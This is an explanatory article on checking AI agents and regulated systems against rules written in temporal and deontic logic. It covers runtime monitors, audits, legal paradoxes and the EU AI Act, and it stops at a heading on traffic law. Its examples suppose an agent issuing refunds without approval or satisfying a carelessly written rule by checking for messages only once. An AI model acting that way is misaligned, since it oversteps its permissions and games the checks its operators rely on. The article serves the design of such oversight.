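# Checking AI products against safety rules and regulations with temporal logic

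## What is a temporal-logic rule, and how can an AI system satisfy or break it?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about the order and timing of events. Engineers write a rule as a formula in one of these languages, and a program checks a record of what a system did against the formula. Researchers developed this method for computer programs and chips and now apply it to AI products, because many of the rules that businesses and regulators set for those products concern what must happen before or after something else.

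Take an online shop whose customer service runs on an AI agent, meaning a language model that reads messages and acts through software tools. This agent can look up orders, issue refunds and pay bills. The shop sets it two rules:

- No refund before approval: (not refund) W approval
- The agent eventually pays every invoice: G(invoice → F paid)

W means "until, if ever", G means "always", F means "eventually", and the arrow means "if ... then". The refund rule says that no refund is issued until approval, which may never come. The invoice rule says that whenever an invoice arrives, payment comes then or later.

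Both rules resemble examples in recent research. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) use a refund policy that requires prior approval, and point out that such a policy depends on earlier actions as well as the current one. The same refund, for the same amount, may break the rule on Monday and comply on Tuesday if it was approved in between. The invoice rule appears in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, where Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) note that paying immediately and paying months later both comply. A filter that looks at one message at a time therefore cannot check either rule.

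The formulas describe only what happens. The "must" and "may" of ordinary rules belong to deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition.

### Traces and atomic propositions

A trace is the ordered record of what a system and its environment did, one step after another. A log is a recorded trace. At each step, basic statements such as "the agent issues a refund" are either true or false. Logicians call these statements atomic propositions, and the shop's rules need four of them: *refund*, *approval*, *invoice* and *paid*. A log of a conversation contains sentences and tool calls, so a labelling function has to determine which propositions are true at each step. Its output is a sequence of sets, one set of true propositions per step, and the logic uses only this sequence.

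Here is a short one.

| Step | Event | True at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A customer asks for her money back | nothing |
| 1 | The courier sends an invoice for the returned parcel | invoice |
| 2 | A supervisor approves the refund | approval |
| 3 | The agent issues the refund | refund |
| 4 | The agent pays the courier | paid |

Researchers differ in what they count as a step. Alamdari and colleagues treat each input to the model and the output that follows it as one step. They also allow each sentence of a long answer to be its own step, with an empty input. Xiao and colleagues count only the agent's actions. They record a tool's reply as part of the call that produced it, and they use incoming messages to update the background facts without adding a step. Under this definition, the table above would have only two steps, the refund and the payment, and the approval would be a fact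 already recorded when the agent issues the refund.

### What the operators mean

The language of the two rules is linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic of single traces. Let φ and ψ stand for any formulas. Whether a formula holds at step i of a trace depends on the following definitions:

- An atomic proposition holds at step i if it is true there. The words "not", "and" and "or" work as usual, and "φ → ψ" holds wherever φ is false or ψ is true.
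- X φ ("next") holds at i if φ holds at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at i if ψ holds at some step j ≥ i and φ holds at every step from i up to, but not including, j.
- F φ ("eventually") holds at i if φ holds at some step j ≥ i.
- G φ ("always") holds at i if φ holds at every step j ≥ i.
- φ W ψ ("until, if ever") holds at i if φ U ψ holds there or G φ does.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. Only the temporal operators X and U are necessary, since F φ is short for "true U φ", G φ is short for "not F not φ", and W can be defined using U and G.

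Standard LTL applies to traces that never end, so we assume that nothing relevant happens after step 4. The trace satisfies the refund rule because step 2 has *approval* and neither earlier step has *refund*. The invoice rule's implication must hold at every step, and it holds trivially where no invoice arrives. An invoice arrives only at step 1, and a later step has *paid*, so the trace satisfies this rule too.

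If we swap steps 2 and 3, so that the agent refunds the customer before the supervisor approves, the trace breaks the rule, because a refund precedes the only approval and "never a refund" is also false. If the approval and the refund fall in the same step, the rule holds, because the definition of U covers only the steps *before* j. That result is right if the trace is divided so that a step consists of an approval and the refund made in response, but wrong if a step can contain a refund followed by its approval.

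If the refund rule used U instead of W, it would also require that approval eventually comes. The trace of a customer asking only about opening hours could not then satisfy the rule unless a supervisor approved a refund the customer had not requested. Xiao and colleagues want this stronger requirement in one worked example, where their guarantee requires an approval, forbids refunds before it and caps the amount at $42.

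X is the operator most sensitive to what counts as a step. For example, G(refund → X confirmation) means that the step after every refund must be a confirmation. If incoming messages count as steps, the agent breaks this rule when a customer types "thanks" between the refund and the confirmation.

### Where the operators come from

The letters F and G come from tense logic, which the philosopher Arthur Prior introduced in the late 1950s. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, adapted a fragment of it to check computer programs. Correctness proofs at the time mostly dealt with programs that take an input, compute and stop. An operating system is meant to keep running, so Pnueli proposed that it is correct if it responds properly to each request. He wrote this as G(p → Fq), which means that whenever p is true, q will eventually be true. If p is *invoice* and q is *paid*, this is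 the shop's rule. He also showed that a computer can always decide whether a formula of this form holds for a system with finitely many states.

Chip designers adopted temporal logic. De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* mentions Intel's ForSpec and the standard language PSL, both of which extend LTL with patterns for sequences of events. Specialists in business processes adopted variants for traces that end, such as the handling of a purchase order or an insurance claim. Both forms are relevant to AI agents, because an agent keeps responding to new inputs, like Pnueli's operating system, and also finishes each case, like a business process.

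### Safety and liveness

If the agent breaks the shop's refund rule, it does so at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the breach. A breach of the invoice rule has no such moment, because however long the courier has waited, the money might still arrive tomorrow.

Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined this contrast formally in *Defining Liveness*. A rule is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a trace that satisfies the rule. It is a liveness property if every finite trace can be continued into one that satisfies the rule. "Safety" here is a technical term that has nothing to do with harm. For example, a rule that the agent must never use a semicolon is a safety property.

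The refund rule passes the safety test, since any violation contains a refund with no approval at or before it, and the trace up to that refund is beyond repair. The invoice rule passes the liveness test. Take any unfinished log, however full of unpaid bills, add one payment and then silence, and the result satisfies the formula. (That one payment settles several invoices at once is a weakness of the formula, and more expressive logics cure it.)

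Many rules are neither pure safety properties nor pure liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider give the example of "until", which combines the safety property that nothing forbidden happens before the awaited event with the liveness property that the awaited event does happen. The liveness part is the difference between U and W in the refund rule. They also proved that every property of traces is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. An auditor can therefore try to separate the part of a complicated rule whose violation could show up in a log while the system is still running from the part whose violation could not.

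### Three verdicts for an unfinished trace

A monitor is a program that reads a trace and reports whether it satisfies a rule. It usually has to report before the trace ends, but the definitions above require the whole trace. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart therefore use three verdicts: the rule is satisfied if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies it, violated if no continuation does, and undecided otherwise. They think two verdicts would mislead, because a tester needs to know whether a rule has been met for good or could still be broken. Their example, that nothing bad may happen until a program has called its initialisation function, has almost the same form as the refund rule.

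In the shop example, the verdict on the refund rule is "undecided" at steps 0 and 1. Approval arrives at step 2, so the verdict becomes "satisfied" and stays that way. If the agent had issued the refund at step 1, the verdict would have become "violated" and stayed that way, even if approval came later.

The invoice rule stays undecided throughout, even after the courier has been paid, because another invoice may arrive and go unpaid. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) generalize this to rules of the form G(request → F response). Any finite trace can continue with only requests forever, which violates the rule, or with only responses forever, which satisfies it. Since no finite trace can settle whether the rule holds, they conclude that a run-time monitor is never useful for such a rule. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite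 Traces* (2018) likewise names the dominance of the inconclusive verdict as the main disadvantage of the three-valued approach.

This causes a problem when rules are combined. Suppose the shop joined its two rules with "and" into a single formula. Before approval, a premature refund could still violate the combined rule. After a proper approval, only the invoice part remains open, and no continuation will ever produce a verdict of satisfied or violated. Amjad and colleagues use the established term "ugly" prefix for such a beginning of a trace. It seems better to monitor the rules one by one, so that the shop can also see which rule the agent broke.

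### What happens when the session ends

The invoice rule causes trouble because LTL assumes that a trace never ends, but customer-service sessions do end. LTL on finite traces (LTLf) keeps the same operators and gives the trace a last step. In De Giacomo and Vardi's version, F φ means that φ holds at some step up to and including the last, and G φ means that φ holds at every step through the last. X φ is false at the last step because there is no next one, so the rule G(refund → X confirmation) fails if the agent's final action is a refund.

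Once a session has ended, every formula is either true or false. For each step of the example, the table shows the three-valued verdict if the session is still open and the LTLf verdict if it ends there.

| After step | Refund rule, session open | Refund rule, session closed | Invoice rule, session open | Invoice rule, session closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | undecided | satisfied | undecided | satisfied |
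| 1 | undecided | satisfied | undecided | violated |
| 2 | satisfied | satisfied | undecided | violated |
| 3 | satisfied | satisfied | undecided | violated |
| 4 | satisfied | satisfied | undecided | satisfied |

The last column shows whether a required response is still pending, which the three verdicts don't show. ContrAgent, a supervision system for AI agents by Xiao and colleagues, tracks this. While a response is missing, the system treats the rule as active, since the agent can still comply. At the end of the session, it sends the agent a message for each pending duty, and any duty the agent then leaves undone counts as a failure. A monitor can therefore still help somewhat with the invoice rule, by reminding the agent during the session and checking compliance at the end.

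On an infinite trace, G F φ means that φ holds infinitely often, but De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace it means only that φ holds at the last step. If a shop wrote the rule "the agent keeps checking for new messages" this way, an agent could satisfy it by checking only once, at the last step before closing.

Researchers also disagree about when the finite reading is legitimate. Amjad and colleagues hold that a monitor normally sees a finite piece of behaviour that continues, and that treating the piece as a completed trace is a mistake. This objection has little force for the refund rule in a single chat, because the chat does end. It has more force for invoices. If the courier allows thirty days for payment and the chat lasts ten minutes, checking the chat as a closed session will show a breach by the agent on almost every bill. The sensible trace for that rule is the shop's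 accounts over a quarter or a year. Somebody has to choose where that trace ends, because the logic doesn't determine it.

### Time limits, measurements and individual cases

Some rules need more than LTL offers:

- Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches time limits to the operators, as in "the shop pays every invoice within thirty days", G(invoice → F[0, 30 days] paid).
- Signal temporal logic (STL) adds quantities measured over continuous time, as in "whenever a delivery robot is within two metres of a person, its speed falls below half a metre per second within one second".
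- First-order temporal logic can speak of individual people, files or orders, as in "for every order x, no refund for x before approval of x".

Pnueli had already raised the question of whether a system responds within ten milliseconds or ten seconds, but set it aside. A time limit turns the invoice rule from a liveness property into a safety property, because thirty-one days without payment is a breach that nothing can undo. A monitor with a reliable clock can therefore report violations.

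The order-by-order version fixes a flaw in the refund rule. The first approval permanently satisfies (not refund) W approval, so the agent could then refund a hundred other customers without asking anyone. This does no harm in a session about one order, but it makes the rule close to worthless over a day's log of the whole shop.

A rule can include numbers without needing a stronger logic. "The refund is at most $42" is true or false of each refund, so it can serve as an atomic proposition. Xiao and colleagues treat such comparisons this way.

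### Rules for a product and tests of a model

The refund rule applies to the shop's product, not to the language model in general. The model can't issue refunds until a shop connects it to a payment system, and another shop using the same model may allow small refunds without approval. Public discussion of AI safety, by contrast, mostly concerns questions about general models, such as whether a language model will help with a cyberattack or whether clever prompts can defeat its training.

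Alamdari and colleagues make this distinction between model-level and product-level safety. They argue that acceptable behaviour depends on the product, its sector and the jurisdiction where the company operates. For example, a financial product might have to get human authorisation for any transaction above $10,000. They are concerned above all with small and medium-sized companies, which buy in a model, cannot see inside it and have to work out for themselves what due diligence requires. They cite Air Canada as a warning, because a tribunal held it responsible in 2024 for false statements by its chatbot. The case illustrates who bears liability better than it illustrates temporal rules, since the fault had little to do with the order of events.

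A product rule can also stay in use when the model is replaced. Xiao and colleagues write their formulas about tool calls, not a model's internals, so the same rules work for any agent with the same tools. They applied one set unchanged to recorded sessions from agents built on 23 different models. A company that replaces its model every few months would have to repeat its model tests each time, but it could keep the same formulas.

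Neither kind of checking replaces the other. Checking a formula about refunds will not show whether a model insults customers. Catching insults this way requires a rule about them and a reliable way to recognise them. An agent can also score well on a general safety test and still fail to wait for the supervisor.

### From design to audit

A formula can be of use at four points in a product's life, and the question it answers is a little different at each.

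At the design stage, the rules may exist before the agent does, and they can conflict. Xiao and colleagues test whether an agent could satisfy all of their rules together. For instance, a rule that caps calls to a tool at five conflicts with one that requires more than seven. If the designers also have a mathematical model of the system, they can try model checking, which tests whether every possible run of the model satisfies the formula. Bauer and colleagues note that model checking needs a precise description of the system, and that the number of states often becomes too large to examine.

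Before release, the shop tests the agent on made-up customers and uses a monitor to check each resulting trace against the formula. The formula serves as what testers call an oracle, which decides whether an output is acceptable. These tests cover only the situations that someone thought to try.

While the agent runs, the monitor checks the trace as it grows. It often does this by progression, which means rewriting the formula after each step into what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. The monitor needs no model of the agent. Bauer and colleagues stress that the method therefore suits black-box systems, whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not. A monitor placed between the agent and its tools can also stop an unapproved refund before any money moves.

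An audit applies the formula to logs after the fact. As Alamdari and colleagues observe, an auditor can do this by running an ordinary monitor on longer and longer portions of the log. The audit and the live monitor can reach different verdicts, but Xiao and colleagues prove that they agree for safety properties, provided the environment has behaved as the rule assumes. For example, the live monitor flags an agent as soon as it breaks the refund rule, but an agent that never pays the courier can pass every live check and fail only once the log is closed.

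## Can temporal logic express obligations, permissions and exceptions?

The formulas for refunds and invoices sort traces into those that satisfy a rule and those that break it. Ordinary rules often also say what must happen after a violation. Suppose the shop adds a rule that an agent which has issued a refund without approval must report this to the supervisor. If the shop joins this rule to the refund rule with "and", the combined formula is false on every trace with an unapproved refund, whether or not the agent reports it. Checking the rules separately is better because it shows when an agent broke the refund rule but kept the reporting rule. But the two formulas don't specify whether the report makes amends for the refund.

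Governatori (2014) argues in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* that obligations and prohibitions differ from other constraints because they can be violated. A database that requires a customer number for every order cannot hold an order without one, but people can and do break norms, and the result is an illegal situation, not a contradiction. The law may also allow the offender to compensate for the violation, which makes the situation legal again, though less ideal than if there had been no violation.

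A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that arises because someone has broken another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples: if you have hurt your friend, you should apologise, and if you return the books late, you must pay a fine. Such duties are common in law and morals because people often neglect their primary duties, and what they do next still matters. They have caused more problems for deontic logic than anything else.

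### Chisholm's paradox

The usual starting point is standard deontic logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes as a normalised version of a system that the philosopher G. H. von Wright proposed in 1951. It adds one operator to ordinary logic: O p means that p is obligatory. Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, O(not p), and permitted if it is not forbidden, which gives P p = not O(not p). The logic has two axioms about duties:

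- O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If an implication is obligatory and its condition is too, so is its consequence.
- O p → not O(not p). Duties never conflict.

A further rule makes every logical truth obligatory, mainly for mathematical convenience. The axiom O p → p is deliberately left out, since people do not always do what they ought to. In the standard semantics, some possible worlds are acceptable from the standpoint of the actual one, and O p is true if p holds in all of them. The actual world need not be among them.

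In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a simple case that this logic cannot handle. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, write it like this:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours: O go
2. It ought to be the case that he tells them in advance if he goes: O(go → tell)
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: not go → O(not tell)
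4. Jones doesn't go: not go

By the first axiom, statement 2 implies O go → O tell. Together with statement 1, this yields O tell. Statements 3 and 4 yield O(not tell) by ordinary logic. But by the second axiom, O tell rules out O(not tell). The four statements therefore contradict each other, although in English they describe an unremarkable situation.

The obvious repairs don't work well. Dropping the second axiom removes the formal contradiction, but Jones still has to tell and not tell, and the rest of the logic then makes everything obligatory. Rewriting statement 2 as "go → O tell" makes it follow from statement 4, because an implication with a false condition is automatically true. Rewriting statement 3 as O(not go → not tell) makes it follow from statement 1. Neither rewriting seems right, since each English sentence adds something the others don't imply. Several proposed repairs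 also lead to a "pragmatic oddity". In the Internet Encyclopedia's version of the puzzle, which concerns a broken promise, they imply that you ought to keep your promise and also apologise for breaking it.

### Duties with conditions

Dyadic deontic logic gives the obligation operator two arguments. O(q / p) means that q is obligatory in circumstances where p holds, so Jones's duties become O(go / true), O(tell / go) and O(not tell / not go). On a common reading, situations are ranked from better to worse, and O(q / p) is true if q holds in the best situations where p does. In the best situations overall, Jones goes and tells. In the best situations where he stays at home, he says nothing. All three duties can therefore hold even though he doesn't go.

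The contradiction would return if the logic let us turn both conditional duties about telling into unconditional ones, so dyadic systems have to restrict this step. José Carmo and Andrew Jones's 2002 system allows it only where the condition is fixed. The system also distinguishes ideal duties from actual ones. If you have decided to break a promise, ideally you ought to keep it and not apologise, but actually you ought to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings, and that it is unclear which kind of duty should guide you, since you cannot fulfil both. It suggests that they are ordinary duties in force at different times.

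That idea favours temporal logic, and it suits many business rules. For example, the agent's duty to wait for approval comes before its duty to report a premature refund. But timing doesn't resolve every case. Gupta and colleagues repeat an example in which there are dogs but there ought to be none. If there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning sign, and if there are dogs, there ought to be one. All these duties are in force at once, and only their conditions distinguish them.

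### Achievement and maintenance

Adding time allows a distinction that standard deontic logic lacks, between two common kinds of duty that are in force for some interval. An achievement duty requires something to happen at least once in the interval, as when the shop must pay a courier within thirty days. A maintenance duty requires something to hold throughout the interval, as when the shop must keep card numbers encrypted until a customer closes her account. Prohibitions are maintenance duties, because the forbidden thing must stay absent.

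The obvious translation uses F (eventually) for achievement duties and G (always) for maintenance duties. An achievement duty without a deadline is then a liveness property, and a maintenance duty is a safety property. Permissions, exceptions and compensation also need formulas. Governatori tried to write them for a small invented statute and concluded that LTL might be unsuitable.

### A fictional Privacy Act

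Governatori modelled his Privacy Act on Australian privacy law. It has three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order authorising it.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

The Act defines personal and medical information so that they do not overlap. Governatori classifies the possible situations as follows.

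| Situation | Status |
|---|---|
| There is a court order | compliant |
| No order; the organisation collects personal information but destroys it unread | weakly compliant |
| No order; it collects personal information and does not destroy it | not compliant |
| No order; it collects medical information | not compliant |
| No order; it collects neither | compliant |

If a situation fits more than one row, each verdict applies to its own part of the conduct. Suppose an organisation without a court order collects both kinds of information, then destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the collection of personal information but does not permit it, so under section 3 the organisation had no right to collect medical information either. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed that the medical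 collection was illegal.

To write the Act in LTL, he treats a prohibition as a maintenance duty and translates "collecting personal information is forbidden" as G(not personal). If permission is the absence of a prohibition, "permitted" becomes "not G(not personal)", which is the same as F personal.

Section 2 then causes a problem. It applies when a prohibition is in force and someone has broken it, but "G(not personal) and personal" is a contradiction, because the first part says that no collection happens. Deontic logic has no such difficulty, since O(not p) and p can both be true. Governatori therefore adds an operator for compensation, ⊗. The formula φ ⊗ ψ holds if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some step and ψ holds then or later. In his final version, *order* means that a court order authorises the collection, and *destroyed* means that the organisation destroys the information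 unread:

- N1: not order → (not personal ⊗ destroyed)
- N2: order → F personal
- N3: G(not personal) → G(not medical)
- N4: F personal → F medical

The organisation in the example collects both kinds of information at step 1 and destroys the personal information at step 2, and there is never a court order. N1 holds because the destruction follows the collection. N2 holds trivially because there is no order. N3 holds because the organisation collects personal information, which makes the condition of N3 false. N4 holds because both collections happen. The run therefore satisfies the formulas, although the lawyers considered it illegal. In effect, N3 lifts the ban on collecting medical information as soon as the organisation breaks the ban on collecting personal information.

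### Three formulas in reply

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, attribute the problem to the translation, which turns permission to do something into a claim that it will happen. Taken literally, N2 requires an organisation with a court order to eventually collect personal information, though the Act only permits it to. N4 likewise implies that anyone who will collect personal information will also collect medical information.

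Instead of translating the sections one by one, they write a formula in ordinary LTL for each class of run:

- Fully compliant: G(order or (not order and not personal and not medical))
- Weakly compliant: F(not order and personal) and G((not order and personal) → F destroyed) and G(not order → not medical)
- Violating: F(not order and (medical or (personal and not F destroyed)))

Every run satisfies exactly one of these formulas. The disputed run fails the first at step 1, where the organisation collects information without an order. It meets the earlier parts of the formula for weak compliance, because the organisation collects personal information without authorisation and destruction follows, but it fails the last part because the organisation also collects medical information at step 1. Collecting medical information also makes the third formula true, so the run is a violation, as the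 lawyers said. If the organisation had not collected it, the run would have been weakly compliant.

The formulas still simplify the Act. Their propositions don't distinguish one set of data from another, so a single destruction excuses every earlier collection, just as one payment settled several invoices in the shop. They also set no deadline for the destruction, so a monitor could never report that an organisation has failed to destroy what it took. Alechina and colleagues point out that a real law would set a time limit. They would also prefer to express the defence with the formula (not read) U destroyed, as a property of the whole run.

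Governatori had already conceded part of their case. He wrote that his example refutes one formalisation, not LTL as such, and that one could work out which runs comply and then write formulas that match them. He thought such formulas useless, partly because a system will always satisfy a formula derived from its own runs. This objection does not apply to Alechina and colleagues' formulas, which were derived from the Act and can be used to detect violations in runs that nobody has examined before.

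His other objection, that people have to do the legal reasoning before they can write the formulas, is harder to answer. None of the three formulas contains a permission. Section 3 bans medical collection unless the organisation may collect personal information, and section 1 allows that only under a court order. Alechina and colleagues combined the two by hand and wrote "not order → not medical". If a legislature later accepted the customer's consent as an alternative to a court order, it would need to amend only section 1, but somebody would have to change the condition in all three formulas. Such updates are easy with three sections but would invite mistakes with three hundred.

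So LTL can classify the runs correctly under this Act, but it doesn't derive how the Act's permissions and exceptions combine. Governatori also traces his paradox to a source outside temporal logic. If a compensated violation leaves things in a legal state, and "permitted" means true in at least one legal state, then the violation counts as permitted. He says the paradox is easy to reproduce in standard deontic logic, and conjectures that it also affects other logics that define permission this way.

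### Exceptions in the rules for blood banks

Researchers had already found a way to leave some of this combining to a program. Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues (2008), in *Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance*, studied the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for blood banks, which record each donation and test in a database. In shortened form, three of the statements are:

1. The bank must test every donation of blood or a blood component for hepatitis B, except as statement 2 specifies.
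2. The bank need not test donations of source plasma, a blood component, for hepatitis B.
3. To test for hepatitis B, the bank must use a screening test kit.

A lawyer can merge these into one duty to test every donation other than source plasma with a screening kit. Dinesh and colleagues advise against merging by hand. The full version of statement 1 has six exceptions, other statements qualify those exceptions, and the merged duty can become exponentially larger than the original text. They keep the statements separate and label each one as an obligation or a permission. A new expression, by₂(φ), means that φ holds according to statement 2:

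- Statement 1, obligation: if donation(x) and not by₂(not F tested(x)), then F tested(x)
- Statement 2, permission: if donation(x) and plasma(x), then not F tested(x)
- Statement 3, obligation: if by₁(F tested(x)), then F screened(x)

At each step of the trace, the checker finds the statements whose conditions hold and attaches their conclusions to the step as notes. Suppose donation *a* is source plasma and donation *b* is not. Statement 2 produces the note "not F tested(a)", so by₂ is true for *a* and the duty in statement 1 doesn't apply to it. Statement 2 produces no such note for *b*, so statement 1 produces "F tested(b)". The bank can still test *a* without a violation, because no trace can violate a permission. It violates statement 1 if it never tests *b*. The note about *b* remains whether or not the bank tests *b*, so statement 3 can still refer to what statement 1 required.

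Under this approach, a permission is not a prediction and matters only when it removes a duty. This also explains why statement 3 leaves the bank free to test plasma with some other kit, since statement 1 never required that test.

References between statements can take a lot of computation to evaluate, and they can be circular. For example, a statement that requires something exactly when it does not require it stays undetermined. In the blood-bank rules, however, Dinesh and colleagues found that a single copy of the other statement was always enough to settle a reference. Their program could therefore replace each reference with a plain condition before it checked any data. From statements 1 and 2, it derives a duty to test every donation that is not source plasma. Alechina and colleagues took this kind of step by hand for the Privacy Act.

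The prototype built by Dinesh and colleagues covered 12 sentences, 7 of them obligations and 5 permissions, with 8 references between them. Removing the references took 26 seconds. The checker then needed 12 seconds for a database state with 100 donations and 1,042 seconds for one with 10,000, so the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of donations. The data were synthetic, and the tests covered single states, not long histories. Dinesh and colleagues considered the method practical for auditing medium-sized traces but too slow for live monitoring. They had to write the formulas themselves, and the logic cannot directly express a duty to allow something. It also treats "obligatory" and "permitted" as labels on whole sentences, which does not address questions about conflicting duties.

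### Newer systems

More recent work tries to handle exceptions and broken duties together. Much of it builds on methods for reasoning with defeasible rules, which apply unless something overrides them. In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) use Plato's example that you ought to return what you have borrowed, but not if it is a weapon whose owner has since gone mad. Their system treats each norm as a rule of inference and lists what must and must not follow from the facts for the rule to apply. It can represent conflicting norms, but the underlying language has no temporal operators.

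Gupta and colleagues use answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and a solver searches for sets of conclusions that fit them. These programs distinguish "p is false" from "there is no evidence for p", and Gupta and colleagues use the difference to drop a duty once its violation is established. Jones must go unless it is established that he isn't going. The solver then accepts two situations, one in which he goes and tells and another in which he does neither. The warning-sign example works the same way. This is a simple way to find out what someone should do next, but it drops the broken duty, which an auditor would want to keep on record.

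The most complete combination of time and duty among these systems is DeoTEL, which Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, built by adding obligations to a temporal form of answer set programming. They illustrate it with rules for a pandemic:

- If you test positive, you must stay in quarantine until you test negative.
- If you test positive and are in quarantine, you must report your quarantine before you test negative.
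- While you are breaking the duty to quarantine, you must not report that you are in quarantine.

These are, respectively, a maintenance duty, an achievement duty and a contrary-to-duty obligation. DeoTEL carries duties forward in time with a device called a repeater. Once a positive test triggers the maintenance duty, the repeater produces a new duty to be in quarantine at every step until the negative test. If you go out on Tuesday, you break that day's duty but still have a duty to quarantine on Wednesday. For the achievement duty, the repeater produces a duty to report only at the step when you report or the deadline arrives, so you fulfil or break it once.

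This makes it possible to count breaches. If O applied to a whole temporal formula instead, a duty to pay by January would imply a duty to pay by February, March and every later date. A single payment would then fulfil any number of duties that nobody had stated.

The pandemic rules can also conflict. Someone who delays reporting until the deadline and has left quarantine by then has both a duty to report and a duty not to report. Standard deontic logic treats this as a contradiction. DeoTEL rejects the conflict only if the trace doesn't show whether the person reported. If it does, both duties can coexist, because one of them has been broken.

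The same scheme can express compensation, cancellation and exceptions. One rule can require anyone who breaks quarantine to pay a fine by the end of the month, and another can cancel the remaining duties when the lockdown ends. An explicit permission can also override the duty to quarantine, for example by allowing someone to go out during an emergency until it is over. Soldà and colleagues distinguish such a permission from the absence of a prohibition. Permissions therefore have a role of their own, as Governatori had asked, and a duty can have an exception without anyone rewriting it.

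Because DeoTEL is so expressive, the memory needed to decide whether a set of its rules can be satisfied may grow exponentially with the size of the rules. For a restricted class of rules, which still covers every example in the paper, Soldà and colleagues prove that a translation into LTL exists and stays reasonably small. People can then write duties and exceptions in a form closer to that of the law, and the machine checks the LTL translation. Soldà and colleagues had not yet implemented DeoTEL when they published it, and their examples were textbook puzzles, not regulations in force.

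## Which parts of real regulations have been written as formulas?

Researchers have also applied these logics to laws in force, and have made the most progress on laws about events that machines already record. They have checked recordings of thousands of vehicles against formulas for traffic law, and have found violations of privacy law in an organisation's own log. They have also encoded a few articles of the EU's AI Act and listed what a logic would need to express for the Act.

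### The EU AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. It prohibits some uses of AI and places duties on those who build, import or use systems that it classes as high-risk. In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025) examined the text to identify the kinds of statement a formal version would have to handle.

| Feature | Article | Example |
|---|---|---|
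| Duty | 8(1) | High-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements |
| Contrary-to-duty obligation | 20(1) | If a high-risk system does not conform, its provider must fix, withdraw, disable or recall it |
| Duty of a particular party | 16(c) | Providers must have a quality management system |
| Belief | 20(1) | The duty to act applies to providers who "consider or have reason to consider" that a system does not conform |
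| Time | 23(1) | Importers must verify that a system conforms before they place it on the market |
| Exception | 5(1) | Law enforcement may not use real-time remote biometric identification in public places, unless certain objectives require it |
| Vagueness | 5(1) | Those objectives must make the use "strictly necessary" |

Many provisions combine several of these features. The duty in Article 20(1) arises from a breach, falls on the provider, depends on what the provider believes and requires immediate action. A provider with a faulty system does not break this rule if it has no reason to suspect the fault. A checker would therefore need one proposition for the fault and another for what the provider had reason to believe.

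The timing in a rule is often easy to write as a formula. Under Article 23(2), an importer with sufficient reason to think that a system does not conform must not place it on the market until it does. In LTL this is G(doubt → ((not market) W conforms)), which has the same form as the shop's refund rule. It is harder to decide when an importer's reasons are sufficient to make *doubt* true.

Lawniczak and Benzmüller tested some of the features in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks formal proofs and can search for them. Standard deontic logic was enough for the prohibitions they encoded from Article 5. They used Carmo and Jones's dyadic logic for duties that follow a breach. In one example, a high-risk system does not meet the requirements, and the program automatically derived the provider's duty to inform the authorities from a rule that applies in such cases. It also found a model in which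 all the statements are true, so they don't contradict each other as Chisholm's four do in standard deontic logic.

Lawniczak and Benzmüller had less success representing who has a duty. They encoded a logic with an operator for "agent *a* sees to it that *p*", but the program could not find a model for it, presumably because all its models are infinite. They then added agents to the dyadic logic. A version with a separate duty operator for each type of agent could handle duties that arise after a breach, but the program found only models with at most two possible worlds. A more flexible version did not handle such duties well, and its models had only one world. They had not yet tried to represent time, beliefs, exceptions or vagueness.

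A proof also depends on how well the formulas match the law. Their formula for social scoring applies only to systems that public authorities use. Article 5(1)(c) has no such limit in the text they quote, so the formula would not prohibit a private company's social scoring. The limit resembles one in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act. Isabelle cannot detect this kind of mistake, because the formula is consistent.

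Even with a complete formalisation, a monitor could check few of these requirements from an AI system's own trace, because most of the duties in the table fall on organisations. A customer-service agent's log contains messages and tool calls, which don't show whether the company has a quality management system. Someone could check Article 23(1) against an importer's inspection and sales records, but those come from a different source. Article 50 of the Act is closer to a requirement on behaviour. It requires that people who deal with a chatbot learn that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. When it is not obvious, (not answer) W disclosure would be a reasonable formula, and a monitor could check it in each chat's log.

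Current compliance tools mostly deal with the organisational side. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of them in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. Eight are questionnaires, two are chat assistants, and two analyse material such as documentation or benchmark results. None of these designs checks a running product's log against formulas. Tao and colleagues ran six scenarios through the eight questionnaires and studied the 48 resulting reports. They found the tools cover risk classification fairly consistently but are weaker on data governance, robustness and cybersecurity. They warn that relying on such tools may give companies a false sense of compliance.

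### Traffic law

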